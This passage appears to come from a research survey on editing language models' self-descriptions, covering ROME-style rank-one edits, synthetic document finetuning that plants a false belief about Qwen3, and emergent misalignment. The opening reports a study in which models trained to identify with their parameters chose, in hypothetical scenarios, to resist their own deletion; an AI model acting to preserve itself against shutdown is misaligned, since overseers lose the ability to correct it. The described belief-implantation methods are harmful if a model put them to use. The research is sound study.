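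This looks like the two-fact chains used to test ordinary edits. The training supplied the step "I am this set of parameters", and the models combined it with something they had already learned, presumably that people and characters in text usually resist their own end. If so, changing one self-description can have consequences that nobody put in the training data. A ROME or MEMIT edit might have similar consequences if the model used the edited statement whenever it considered such a decision, but Hao and Ho did not test either method.

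The models made all of these choices in hypothetical scenarios, without tools or any way to act on their decisions. The study therefore shows that self-statements affect a model's other statements and hypothetical choices, but it does not show how the model would act. The size of the effects is uncertain. Untrained gpt-oss refused to decide in most of the scenarios, and its baseline for deleting the parameters comes from 9 of 64 responses. Hao and Ho also used a single random seed for training. The direction of the effects is more certain, because 72 of the 75 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version went the predicted way.

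The training used 1,200 questions where PALETTE used 12, taught whole answers instead of single words, and let gradient descent determine where the change took effect. The comparison shows that a small amount of training can change a model's use of "I", but not which of these differences mattered.

### Beliefs attached to the name Qwen3

An editor could avoid the first-person pronoun by changing what a model has learned about itself in the third person. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests something close to this with synthetic document finetuning, training the model on about 20,000 documents that say Qwen3 holds a certain false belief. In one case, the documents said that Qwen3 wrongly denies that lipoic acid helps a particular enzyme work. They also stated the truth, so the model could learn a fact about Qwen3 without adopting the mistake.

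The researchers then asked two sets of eight questions, one about what Qwen3 believes and one about the chemistry itself. They varied the system prompt, telling the model that it was Qwen3, telling it that it was Claude, asking it to role-play as Qwen3, or leaving the prompt out.

The trained model reported under every prompt that Qwen3 held the false belief. When asked about the chemistry itself, it gave the false answer more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when it was role-playing. With no system prompt, it mostly behaved as it did when called Claude, although it was the same Qwen model in every case. What it had learned about Qwen3 affected its own answers mainly when the prompt connected it with that name.

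This result suggests that after an edit to a fact such as "Qwen was developed by Alibaba", the model might repeat the new claim about Qwen but not apply it to itself in an ordinary chat. The result may not carry over, though, because it involved a false belief about chemistry rather than a fact about a model's maker, and because a model that starts its answer with "I am Qwen" supplies the name used in the edit.

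The pattern didn't hold for every belief. When the documents said that Qwen3 believed the Great Wall of China was visible from space, a common misconception, the model gave the false answer as often when it was called Claude as when it was called Qwen3. It barely adopted a false belief about haemoglobin under any Qwen3 prompt. It was also less likely to adopt beliefs that could hurt a user, such as one about when a toxic gas can form.

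Reasoning slowed the change. The false belief appeared within 500 training steps under the Qwen3 prompts when the model answered immediately, but reaching the same score took more than 3,000 steps when the model reasoned first.

The researchers consider the result largely negative. They had thought it plausible that the model would act out whatever it had learned about Qwen3, but it did so only some of the time. They add that a model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents. Training the model to think of itself as Qwen3 without any system prompt would help show whether it is following an instruction or acting on how it thinks of itself.

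### Whether rank is the obstacle

Results from training suggest that a rank-one change can be enough to alter a personality. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a rank-one adapter on many examples and shifted a model's conduct broadly, much as training on insecure code had done to GPT-4o. PALETTE's results can't show that a rank-one change is too small, because twelve rank-one changes to the same matrix can add up to a change of rank twelve.

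Such an adapter changes a matrix by $ba^\top$, the same form as a ROME edit. For an input key $k$, this adds $b$ multiplied by $a^\top k$ to the matrix's output. In a ROME edit, $a$ is proportional to $C^{-1}k_*$, where $k_*$ is the subject's key and $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$, and it is scaled so that $a^\top k_* = 1$.

For a personality trait, the change should apply about equally everywhere, so $a^\top k$ should be close to 1 for all keys. The average squared error is

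$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top k - 1)^2\big] = a^\top C a - 2a^\top \mu + 1$$

where $\mu$ is the average key. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = C^{-1}\mu$. Apart from a constant factor, this is ROME's formula with the average key in place of the subject's key.

Suppose each key is either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, with equal probability. Then $C$ is the identity matrix and $\mu$ is $(0, 1)$. A ROME edit for the key $(1, 1)$ has $a = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, so it applies fully to that key and not at all to the other. The trait edit, which also has rank one, has $a = (0, 1)$ and applies fully to both keys. Real keys may not share a component equally, as these two do, in which case a single rank-one change would affect some tokens more strongly than others.

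The choice of $b$ also depends on the examples. If the search only has to make "factual" follow one sentence, it can find a vector that makes the word more likely without affecting the trait. Such a vector would fail if it had to improve thousands of replies. For a broad trait, the main obstacle is therefore probably ROME's objective, which combines a few short targets with an explicit penalty for changing other text.

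Higher rank could help if a trait requires different changes in different situations, such as bluntness in an argument and curiosity in casual conversation. It wouldn't help with several facts about "I" that share a key, because a matrix of any rank gives one output per key. Later layers would still have to read the model's name, maker and abilities from a single vector.

No study here directly separates the effect of rank from the effect of the objective. In *CounterMoral*, low-rank adaptation may have done better than ROME because it had more freedom, because it wasn't tied to a key, or both. A researcher could train a rank-one adapter on the matrix that PALETTE edits in Qwen, once on the twelve questionnaire answers and once on the thousands of examples used for finetuning. If only the adapter trained on thousands of examples matched higher-rank finetuning, the number and variety of examples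 would explain the difference. If both adapters fell short, the restriction to one matrix and one direction would be the more likely cause.
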